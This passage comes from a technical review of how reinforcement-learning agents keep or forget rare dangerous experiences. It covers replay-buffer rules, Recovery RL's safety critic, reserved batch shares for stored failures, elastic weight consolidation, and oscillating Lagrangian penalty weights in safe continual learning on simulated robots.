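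Endpoint Replay avoids this by joining the stored pieces. As transitions leave a small buffer of recent experience, the agent combines each run of ten into one entry, which contains the first state and action, the total discounted reward, and the state and action at the end. Each entry starts where the previous one ended, so training also updates every value used in a target.

With a tenth of the usual storage, the method did better than the full buffer in 6 of 12 Atari games, tied in 1 and did worse in 5. With a fiftieth, it did at least as well in 5 of the 12. A reservoir of single transitions did poorly at both sizes. CLEAR's reservoir may have worked better because it stores unbroken stretches of play. The two studies also measured different things. Panahi and colleagues measured the score on a single game and did not test whether an agent remembered earlier tasks.

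Unanchored targets are a problem for the steps before a fall but not for the fall itself, which ends the episode and so has the penalty alone as its target. If a reservoir keeps a fall but loses the steps before it, the agent can still learn that the last action was fatal. That is enough on the hill, where the player can turn back at the last moment, but on Cart-Pole it is too late by then to prevent the fall.

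Endpoint Replay has the opposite weakness. Its summary of a fall starts up to ten steps earlier, so it keeps the penalty but usually loses the fatal action. It also gives results above its current estimate a weight of 0.7 and results below it a weight of 0.3, because old policies were usually worse than the current one, which makes old returns look too low. If an action loses 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its correct value is −1, but the method's estimate settles at about −0.45. Panahi and colleagues advise against using the method where outcomes are highly random, which includes tasks with occasional disasters.

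### One transition in 100,000

Suppose an agent has experienced 10 million transitions, and the 100 dangerous ones all occurred in the first million. Its buffer can hold 100,000 transitions.

| Rule | What is left of the 100 dangerous transitions |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest | None |
| Random sample of the whole history | One on average, and none in 37% of cases |
| Largest error, fixed on arrival | All, if the danger was among the biggest surprises |
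| Largest error, updated at each replay | Few or none once the agent has learned the danger |
| Largest return, positive or negative | All if the penalty puts them in the top 1%, otherwise probably none |
| Widest coverage | Several, if dangerous states look unusual |
| Strongest exploration | Mainly those that followed a large random action |
| Endpoint Replay | None, because the store reaches back only about 910,000 steps |

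If the danger kept occurring at the same rate, overwriting the oldest transitions would also leave one example on average. The random sample has an advantage only after the agent has become safe. Even then, it preserves the danger's share of the history, which keeps falling. After 100 million transitions, the buffer would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a dangerous one.

None of the rules is based on whether a transition was dangerous. Those that keep dangerous transitions do so because these transitions happen to have some other property, such as a large error or an unusual state.

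### Choosing a rule

De Bruin and colleagues concluded that no single rule suits every task and proposed a procedure. The designer first keeps every experience, which tends to make learning stable, and uses the number of steps the agent needs to reach 90% of its final performance as a first guess for the buffer size. Overwriting the oldest experience suits tasks that need great precision in a few states, but it is risky when exploration fades or when a task, like the pendulum, has several equally good solutions. Keeping a random sample or using the exploration rule suits those cases, although a random sample needs a fairly large buffer. Choosing which stored experiences to replay based on their error can then speed up learning, with importance weights if the environment is random.

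This procedure gave a buffer size of 84,000 transitions for the steel ball, and further tests reduced it to 42,000. If a danger occurs on average once in 100,000 transitions, a stretch of 42,000 would contain no example of it about two times in three. The choice of buffer size is based on average performance, which such a rare danger barely affects, so the designer would see no reason to choose a larger buffer.

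Another consideration is whether old experience still describes the world. The newest evidence comes from *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026), which trained a simulated walking robot that learns a model of its own movements from stored experience. Midway, the researchers halved the strength of its motors. They then compared training on the full history, on the latest 10,000 transitions, and on a mixed store that preserves a broader range of the past.

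| What happened to the motors | Full history | Latest 10,000 | Mixed store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| Alternately weaker and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

These are average returns over five runs. Keeping old data lowered the robot's return after a permanent change but raised it when the old conditions came back. When nothing changed, discarding old data reduced the return by about a fifth. The mixed store did best or practically tied for best in both cases where the motors changed, but it did worse than the full history when they stayed the same.

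Yang and colleagues also designed an automatic test that estimates from the robot's joint movements whether it should discard its old experience. The test selects the latest 10,000 transitions when the motors' response has dropped by at least 40% and the outdated data are clearly older than the rest. This is sensible for learning how the legs now move, but the result applies to the whole buffer, so a robot with weakened motors would also discard its record of a staircase that it can still fall down.

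## Robots trained with a permanent stock of recorded failures

The rules for managing a full buffer don't depend on whether an experience was dangerous. To avoid relying on these rules, engineers can cause and record failures before a robot starts its task, then train the robot on the recordings. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Recovery RL* on six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. Some later systems also reserve part of every training batch for stored failures, so that the robot keeps training on them despite millions of safe transitions.

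### Failures made on purpose

A person can usually cause a failure more gently than an exploring robot. In an early version of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of carefully tipping over a glass so that the robot doesn't have to learn by knocking it off the table. The recordings need to show ways the robot can go wrong, but they don't have to show it succeeding at its task.

For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the two block tasks, a gripper has to pull out a red block without toppling any others. For these, the researchers guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close.

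| Task | What counts as a violation | Recorded transitions | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, layout 1 | Hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation, layout 2 | Hitting an obstacle or the boundary | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, seen only as images | Hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Pulling out a block | Tilting any block by at least 15 degrees | 20,000 | 363 |
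| The same, beside a moving arm | Tilting a block or hitting the arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | Touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 |

### A critic and a second policy

The recordings train a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely a violation is. Its output, Q_risk(s, a), is the discounted probability of a future violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its current behaviour. The cost c is 1 if s is itself a violation and 0 otherwise. Training moves the estimate towards the value on the right:

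Q_risk(s, a) ← c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

This resembles the Q-learning update, with the cost in place of the reward, but it averages over the actions a′ that the agent might take next, whereas Q-learning uses only the best one. A violation ends the episode, so the factor (1 − c) removes everything after it.

If a violation is certain to happen n steps from now, the correct risk estimate is γ_risk to the power n. The most successful agent on the block task used γ_risk = 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, so a certain violation exceeds the threshold when it is six steps away (0.38) but not seven (0.32). In the maze, with γ_risk = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the warning comes only two steps ahead. A larger γ_risk gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

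The agent has two policies. The task policy learns from the reward alone and proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy takes over and chooses an action meant to lower it. One version of the recovery policy learns such actions directly from the critic, and another plans ahead with a learned model of how the robot moves.

When the recovery policy takes over, the agent stores the task policy's proposed action together with the result of the recovery action. The task policy can then learn that proposing to drive into a wall brings it no closer to its goal. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task. On the project's website, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe an agent in the maze that at first bounces back and forth as it keeps trying to go straight through the walls to its goal. By the end of training,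 it takes an efficient route and hardly ever needs the recovery policy.

The task policy can forget a danger without causing harm, as long as the critic still recognises it. But the robot never carries out the actions that the critic blocks, so it gathers no new evidence about them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in a related method, where a critic trained only on a safety policy's actions has rarely encountered the task actions it must evaluate. In Recovery RL, the recordings supply much of the evidence about actions that the robot no longer carries out.

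### Successes and violations

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. The early version of the paper, which used three runs per method instead of ten, reported scores 2 to 80 times as high in simulation. A few violations more or less can change this ratio a lot. The ratio also doesn't show the totals, since one success with no violations gets the same score as 199 successes with 99 violations.

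In total, the earlier methods tended to complete the tasks about as often as Recovery RL, but with many more violations. On the simpler block task, the version that planned ahead had the most successes and the fewest violations.

Four of the five earlier methods used the same kind of critic and the same recordings, so Recovery RL's advantage over them comes from how it uses the critic. In a separate test on the block task, an agent that had not trained on the recordings beforehand did much worse than one that had. Results were still good when the recordings were cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, but cutting them further clearly hurt performance. If the set of 1,000 had the same mix as the full one, it contained only about 18 violations.

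The surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target. In every violation, the critic had failed to detect the danger, so the recovery policy was not active. On the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already active in more than 95% of violations, so either the critic detected the danger too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the accident. Better recordings might help in both cases, but the surgical robot mainly needed a more accurate critic, while the block task also needed better recovery actions.

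### How long the recordings last

Recovery RL's recordings are permanent only if training is short enough. In the pseudocode, the critic's buffer starts with all the recorded transitions, and the agent adds new ones without deleting any. But the implementation limits replay buffers to 1,000,000 transitions, or 100,000 for the block tasks. If the buffers are first-in-first-out, the agent on a block task starts losing its recordings after 80,000 steps and has none left after 100,000.

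The recordings also make up a shrinking share of the data. The critic trains on a batch of 1,000 transitions after every step. On the simpler block task, a batch contains about 18 recorded violations at the start and, if the agent adds no new ones, about 4 by the time the buffer is full. In the maze, the number falls from 116 to about 1. The large batches keep some failures in the training data, but there is no guarantee that every batch will include one.

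Thananjeyan and colleagues also tried freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the task began, which rules out forgetting in both. Performance on the block task dropped, but much less than it did without the recorded failures. Further learning on that task therefore helped both networks more than any forgetting hurt them.

In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns from demonstrations first and then improves by trial and error. Before the second stage, a person spends 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the robot by remote control to record successes, failures and escapes from near-failures. These recordings train a recovery policy and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. The standard procedure is to freeze both after this training.

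On three tasks with a physical robot, this reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same training without the safeguards. In simulation the reduction was 43.6%, and between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in failure over a million steps. When Li and colleagues replaced their predictive model with a critic like Recovery RL's, failures rose by 14% to 92%. This comparison shows that looking ahead with a model can improve the warnings, but it does not test whether freezing the model is better than continuing to train it. Freezing prevents the model from forgetting, as with the Pong blocker, but also from learning about dangers that appear later.

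### Fifty successes and fifty failures

*ExpReS-VLA* (Syed, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies a failure store to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The aim is to adapt a general model to one workplace without erasing its skills. The system learns mainly by imitating successful attempts, so this is not strictly reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises for its memory.

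The method keeps two buffers of 50 attempts each, one for successes and one for failures. For each training batch, it finds the three successes and two failures that look most like the current scene and adds them to the current example. An extra term in the training objective moves the network's internal representation of the scene closer to those of the successes and away from those of the failures.

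Each buffer overwrites its oldest entry when it is full. Successes have their own buffer, so they cannot displace failures. A robot that fails on 2% of its attempts therefore takes about 2,500 attempts to replace all 50 stored failures. But common failures can displace rare ones. If the robot breaks a glass once and then drops a can 50 times, the later failures overwrite the record of the broken glass. The system also favours recent attempts when it chooses from the buffers. After ten rounds of adaptation, an attempt has 37% of its original weight.

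On a simulated benchmark, ExpReS-VLA raised the average success rate from the original model's 77.9% to 88.7%. On five tasks with a physical robot, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 127 of 150 trials and ExpReS-VLA in 147. When the backgrounds and objects were changed, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 16 of 50 trials and ExpReS-VLA in 49.

Only a small part of this improvement came from the failures. Without the failure term, the system still reached 87.3% success in simulation and succeeded in 143 of 150 trials on the physical robot and 48 of 50 under changed conditions. In simulation, the term clearly helped on two of the four groups of tasks, where success rose by more than two percentage points, several times the standard error. On the physical robot, seven trials failed without the term and three failed with it, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one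 time in three.

The design can still forget earlier tasks, because some of the network's weights keep changing and the buffers lose their oldest entries. Syed and colleagues argue that such forgetting is "structurally impossible" because the part of the network that processes images is frozen and the buffers persist, but they acknowledge that buffers of a fixed size may not be enough for months of use. The system also starts a round of adaptation only when fewer than eight of the last ten attempts have succeeded, so a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts would almost never trigger one.

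### Reserving part of every batch

Reserving a share of each batch for stored failures keeps the agent training on them even when they are very rare. If one transition in 100,000 is dangerous, a network trained on uniformly sampled batches of 32 trains on a dangerous transition about once in 3,100 updates. Reserving 10% of each batch raises this to about three per update, however large the rest of the buffer becomes.

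The agent can also correct its mistakes almost as soon as forgetting begins, because with 100 stored failures it checks each one about once every 31 updates.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used a much larger share of unsafe experience for a simulated four-legged robot. They keep separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience, much like the two lists in intrinsic fear, and draw 80% of each batch used to train the critic from the unsafe buffer. They say they do this because a critic trained mostly on safe data can forget failures it saw earlier. When the critic predicts trouble, a filter slightly corrects the robot's action.

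The researchers compared their critic with one trained in the style of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, while the robot was pushed at random.

| Measure | Ju and colleagues, flat ground | SafeFall style, flat ground | Ju and colleagues, uneven ground | SafeFall style, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes flagged as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
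| Average warning before a failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

A large share of unsafe examples should produce this pattern of fewer missed dangers and more false alarms. But the two critics also label their data differently, and Ju and colleagues combine five networks in a way that favours the most pessimistic ones. They did not test other shares, so it is unknown how much the 80% share contributed.

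Other recent systems change the share drawn from the store, or the store's contents, during training. In *Real-DRL* (2025), the share taken from a buffer of difficult cases grows as the system gets closer to its safety limit. The formula includes a constant that could guarantee a minimum share, but the paper's worked example sets it to zero. The example therefore has the same weakness as SAGE's safeguards, because the share is smallest when the system is far from the limit.

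*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) fills part of each batch from a queue of starting positions where safety is hard to achieve. As the controller improves on these positions, others replace them. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026), which improves an AI system's written instructions instead of its weights, removes a failed task from the store once the system has passed it a set number of times in a row. Both rules direct effort to current weaknesses, but they have the same drawback as overwriting the transitions with the smallest errors, because a danger leaves the store once the agent has learned it.

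A safer rule would raise the share when tests show that a skill is getting worse. *Learning from Failures* (2026) applies this kind of rule to a language model's successes, replaying more of them when the model gets worse at reproducing old correct answers. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reserves 20% of each batch for successes, because only 2–5% of attempts succeed early in training. A store of recorded dangers could use either method, but adjusting the share would require regular tests on known dangers, preferably in simulation.

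### What a reserved share can distort

If the store holds too few examples, the network may memorise details of those scenes and fail to recognise the same danger in different light. With DQN's schedule, an agent that takes 10% of its replayed transitions from the store draws from it about 800,000 times per million steps. If the store holds 100 dangerous transitions, the agent replays each one about 8,000 times, compared with 8 times in DQN's ordinary buffer. Syed and colleagues traced one failed trial to a passing shadow and suggested that training on failures can make a robot more sensitive to irrelevant visual details. A store of 1,000 recorded transitions worked well on the block task, which suggests that a small store can be enough, but that task had only one main kind of accident, in a fixed setting.

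A large store can also contain very few examples of one danger. If 990 of 1,000 entries are stumbles and 10 are falls from a loading dock, and stored failures fill 10% of each 32-item batch, a dock fall appears only about once in 31 updates. Reserving a share for each kind of danger would fix this. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence that the balance matters. It trained a robot policy to prefer safe successes over ones that, for example, moved other objects out of place. Drawing training pairs uniformly reduced unsafe successes on one task but increased them on two others. With equal attention to each task, unsafe successes fell on three tasks in all three runs. The length of training also changed, so the balance may not explain the whole difference.

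**Exaggerated risk.** A reserved share inflates the estimated risk, as the half-and-half batches of intrinsic fear do. If one recorded state in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier calculation, other shares give these outputs:

| Real chance of a catastrophe | Output with a 10% share | Output with an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

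With a threshold of 0.35, a critic trained with an 80% share would block actions whose real risk is well below 1 in 1,000. A designer who knows how common dangerous states are can convert the outputs back into probabilities, but that frequency is hard to estimate for a rare danger. The distortion disappears when the outcome is certain. If driving off the dock always causes a fall, replaying the fall more often does not change the correct answer.

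**Outdated records.** A stored transition stays accurate as long as the robot and its surroundings work the same way. Recovery RL stores transitions and recalculates the risk of later failure with its current policy, so improvements in the policy can lower its estimates. Ju and colleagues store a label that records whether the robot failed within a set number of steps. If an early policy fell after tilting slightly, the label still marks that tilt as unsafe after the robot has learned to recover from it. Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to states further from the failure.

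*SAC-Loco* (2025) avoids old labels by testing the stored states again. It saves the states from the 150 steps before each failure of a simulated four-legged robot and trains a recovery policy that starts from them. It then restarts the robot in each state, lets the recovery policy act and labels the state by whether the robot recovers. This requires a simulator that can recreate the states. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains language models to recover from unsafe reasoning, overwrites its oldest failures because records become outdated, but this risks losing rare ones.

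Increasing the share of recorded failures does not help with a danger that was never recorded. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, point out that writing safety rules in advance means anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour. Staging failures has the same problem, because engineers can stage only the ones they think of. Low and Kumar instead train a safety model on a small number of labelled examples and estimate how much each step contributed to an unsafe outcome, but someone must still observe and label examples of the danger.

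*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) shows how much can depend on training before the task. Its agent switches to a safety policy when it detects danger, as in Recovery RL. With one pretrained safety policy, the agent made no mistakes in three runs, while with the worst it made more than 25. On a version of Cart-Pole, every mistake happened after the agent had switched to the safety policy, so it switched too late. In a typical case, the networks' risk estimates differed sharply just before the mistake, a sign that the networks had little training data for that situation. Switching earlier when the estimates differ could help with unrecorded dangers, though networks trained on the same incomplete recordings may also produce the same wrong estimate.

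## Damaged robots and a coffee mug: safety limits when the task changes

The robots in the previous experiments mostly kept the same body and task while they learned. A robot that loses a leg has to learn a new way of moving, and by the time an engineer replaces the leg, the robot may have forgotten how to use it safely. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested this on three simulated robots and found no method that reliably preserved both the robots' skills and their safety.

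The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner that earns reward for speed but should stay below 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it either loses its front or back leg or regains the missing one. Over eight million steps, it spends four million intact, two million without its front leg and two million without its back leg. The ant has four legs, loses two at a time and has a limit of 2.62 metres per second. The third robot is an arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeats all three. It should not tip the coffee mug that stands between it and its goal.

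### The cost limit

Safety violations enter training as a cost, separate from the reward. Each step above the speed limit costs 1. For the arm, the cost of a step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side costs 90 per step. The agent should maximise its expected return J(π) while its expected total cost J_C(π) stays within a limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Coursey and colleagues extend this condition to every task the agent has already learned. A policy therefore fails the condition if it can no longer run safely on four legs, even while the ant has only two. The condition applies to averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still occasionally break the speed limit.

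They set d to 25 for all three robots, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees would be harmless. But the formula adds up the cost of every step. If the program does the same, a single step with the mug tilted 25 degrees reaches the limit for an entire 500-step episode.

The speed limit has a different drawback as a test. A robot that runs badly also runs slowly, so it stays under the limit without having learned anything about it.

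### Protecting the weights that mattered

To reduce forgetting, Coursey and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. When a task ends, the agent saves its weights θ* and estimates how much each one mattered. During the next task it minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (μ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

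where L_new is the ordinary training loss on the new task, Fᵢ is the importance of weight i and μ sets the overall strength of the protection. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the added term to springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

The importance is an approximation to the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a weight affects the network's output. For a policy, the agent averages over N recorded steps:

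Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained DQN agents on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. They scored human-level play on each game as 1 point, for a maximum of 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Agents trained with EWC learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. EWC is still a common baseline. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication on images of digits, Loke, Quadri and colleagues confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

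EWC has a weakness with rare dangers that these tests do not reveal. It estimates the importance of each weight from the steps the agent records. Coursey and colleagues used the last episode of each task, when a well-trained agent is probably avoiding the danger. If so, a weight that matters only near the danger gets an estimated importance close to zero, and EWC leaves it free to change.

In the warehouse example, training in the hall pulls the line weight from −11 towards 1. In this simple model, the importance of the line weight equals the share of recorded steps at the dock edge. With μ = 10 and the corridor weight unchanged at 1, the line weight settles at (1 − 110F) / (1 + 10F), which gives these results:

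| Share of recorded steps at the dock edge | Line weight after training in the hall | Value of "forward" at the dock edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 1 in 50 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | −5 | −4 |

Turning back is worth 0, so EWC keeps the robot safe only if more than 2% of the recorded steps are at the dock edge. At 10%, the robot is safe but also avoids the harmless parking bays, which it now values at −5.

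Recording the danger may not be enough for an agent that chooses among a few separate actions, like the one that played Pong. If such an agent gives a bad move probability p, the importance of that move's score relative to the others is p(1 − p). When p is one in a billion, this is practically zero, so EWC barely resists a rise in the score, even one large enough to make the move likely. This calculation does not apply to the half-cheetah, the ant and the arm, which choose continuous movements.

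Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that their estimates miss weights that matter. They added noise only to weights that, by those estimates, should have had no effect on the network's output, and the game score still fell. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) adds that most studies calculate weights' importance even more crudely than the usual approximation does.

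EWC also needs a signal when one task ends and another begins. Coursey and colleagues gave their agents this signal, which is reasonable when a robot loses a leg. But there is no such signal when a danger gradually disappears from an agent's experience.

### Eight methods on a damaged runner

Plain PPO does not use the cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) chooses policy updates predicted to keep the cost within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost from the reward, with a penalty weight tuned during training, and CPPO-PID tunes that weight with a more responsive rule. PPO+EWC protects old weights but does not use the cost, and the replay agent trains on equal amounts of new and stored experience.

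Coursey and colleagues added two methods of their own. Safe EWC is PPO+EWC with 5 points subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each recorded step's contribution to the weights' importance by 1 plus that step's cost, so that the agent can more easily change weights it used while behaving unsafely.

The forgetting score is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the reward gained through training. The table gives results for the half-cheetah, with standard deviations where Coursey and colleagues report them.

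| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
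| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

The cost totals are useful for ranking the methods but are probably not counts of speeding steps. By the end of training, PPO earned about 3,900 points per 1,000-step episode on the intact robot, which requires an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second. PPO must therefore have been speeding much of the time, but its total for a million-step visit is only about 20,000. The totals may be sums of averages logged at intervals.

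CPO cut the cost from 7,368 to 496 but raised the forgetting score from 0.242 to 0.588. The safety limit may not be the reason, because CPPO-PID cut the cost to 577 and forgot no more than PPO. CPO builds on a different learning method, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), and learned faster in these experiments, so it had more skill to lose when the task changed. The comparison does not include TRPO without the safety limit, which would separate the two explanations.

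Safe EWC had the lowest average cost, but its advantage over CPO is much smaller than the spread over its five seeds (runs with different random starting points). The results for each body are more informative. On the intact robot, Safe EWC's cost was clearly lower, at 433 ± 138 compared with 832 ± 89 for CPO. On the robot without its front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 359 ± 613, compared with 39 ± 39 for CPO.

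*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), an earlier study of the same robots, found the opposite for that last comparison. Without the front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 17 and CPO's was 630. The ranking on a damaged robot so seems to depend on the training settings or on chance. The two studies agree on the intact half-cheetah. In the earlier one, Safe EWC broke the speed limit less than CPO by the fourth visit.

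It is also unclear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. PPO and PPO+EWC have the same forgetting score, 0.242, and the score drops to 0.180 only when a penalty for speeding is added. A slower gait may be easier to remember, a possibility the 2025 study also raises. There is no comparison with PPO that has the same penalty but no EWC.

Coursey and colleagues tried adding five times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO+EWC to the last printed digit. They concluded that the penalty may have been too weak, but the match suggests that it had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient.

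The replay agent had the lowest reward of all and so had little to forget, which means its low forgetting score does not indicate success. PPO is designed to learn from its own fresh rollouts, and old experience seems to have hindered its learning. On the other two robots, the replay agent ran out of memory.

Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as PPO+EWC. It gives the agent no reason to slow down during a task, and it weakens the protection of weights used in unsafe situations, including some the agent may need to get out of those situations. Remembering a danger probably requires strengthening that protection, for example by calculating the weights' importance from a store of recorded dangers. Coursey and colleagues suggest using EWC to preserve the weights that matter for safety, but they did not test this.

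On the ant, Safe EWC's cost was clearly lower than CPO's (312 ± 66 versus 886 ± 86). Most of the other methods were still improving near the end of the sequence, so the ant results provide little evidence about forgetting.

### The arm and the mug

With the mug, the safer methods mostly stopped completing the tasks. Coursey and colleagues calculated the forgetting score here from the success rate instead of the reward.

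| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% ± 17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 85% ± 24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% ± 22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% ± 2 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% ± 17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 14% ± 24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% ± 19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

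Safe EWC succeeded in 39% of attempts at the button, 3% at the tap and none at the drawer. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between safety and success built into the environment. The size of the penalty may matter as much. The 2025 study set the penalty at 5 points per unit of cost by comparing the largest rewards and costs of the running robots, and the 2026 study kept that number for the mug. The half-cheetah loses 5 points per step for speeding, while the arm loses 450 for a mug on its side. The arm can avoid this penalty by staying away from the mug, but then it cannot reach the goal behind the mug. A smaller penalty might have balanced safety and success better.

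The forgetting scores of the unsuccessful methods mean very little. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618 would normally indicate a large improvement between visits, but its success rate changed by at most one percentage point on any task. The score is large because it divides these small changes by an equally small gain from training.

### Violations at the moment of change

The mug tasks come closest to showing an agent forget a danger, because the mug and the rule about it stay the same across tasks. CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and rose again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. Safe EWC showed no such spikes. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety limit when the reward changes.

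The first spike can occur without forgetting, because an arm that can reach the tap without touching the mug has not yet learned a safe route to the button. CPO also estimates cost from its latest rollouts, so it cannot prevent violations in the first rollouts after a change.

The second spike is better evidence, because the arm had already practised with the button for two million steps. If its cost was low at the end of that practice and high when the button task returned, the arm had lost a safe route it had learned. This differs from the usual cycle because the mug was on the table in every episode, and only its combination with the button disappeared from the training data.

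On the button task, Safe EWC was safer than CPO around the change but probably less safe overall, which the spikes alone don't show. Over all the training with the button, CPO's total cost was 8,388 ± 14,744, while Safe EWC's was 42,172 ± 30,739. CPO also pushed the button successfully every time.

The forgetting score cannot show whether an agent has become less safe, because it measures reward or success, not cost. A running robot that forgets the speed limit may run faster when it returns to the task, earn more reward and appear to have forgotten nothing. A loss of safety would show up only in the cost curves, which also include the effects of exploration and new learning.

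A direct measure would be the cost at the start of one visit to a task minus the cost at the end of the previous visit to that task. The researchers could measure both with learning switched off, as in the Pong experiment.

### A penalty weight that swings

An agent can also break a safety limit again and again without forgetting anything, if it tunes its penalty weight during training. PPO-Lagrangian multiplies the cost by a weight λ and, after each batch of experience, adjusts the weight by

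λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

where K_I sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* why this rule overshoots. The weight keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit, so the weight is highest just when the agent no longer needs a stronger penalty. The excess weight pushes the cost well below the limit. The weight then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, and by then the weight is too low to stop the cost from rising further.

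An invented example shows the whole cycle. The cost limit is 25, and a weight of 2 holds the cost steady. The next cost falls by 10 for each unit of weight above 2 and rises by 10 for each unit below. K_I is 0.1, the weight starts at 2, and the first cost is 35. The last column includes a correction proportional to the current violation.

| Update | Cost, ordinary rule | Weight after the update | Cost, with proportional correction |
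|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 28.1 |
| 6 | 35 | 2 | 27.2 |
| 7 | 35 | 3 | 24.5 |

Under the ordinary rule the cycle repeats forever, although the example contains no network and nothing that could be forgotten. If x is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit and k is the effect of the weight on the cost, then for small, frequent updates

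x″ = −k K_I x

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum. The proportional correction adds a term −k K_P x′, which acts like friction and makes the swings die out.

To distinguish this oscillation from forgetting, a researcher could hold λ constant while the policy keeps learning. The oscillation should stop, but forgetting could continue. Switching off all learning would stop both. In the mug experiments, the oscillation cannot explain CPO's spikes, because CPO does not carry a penalty weight over from one update to the next. Safe EWC's penalty is fixed, so it cannot oscillate in this way either.

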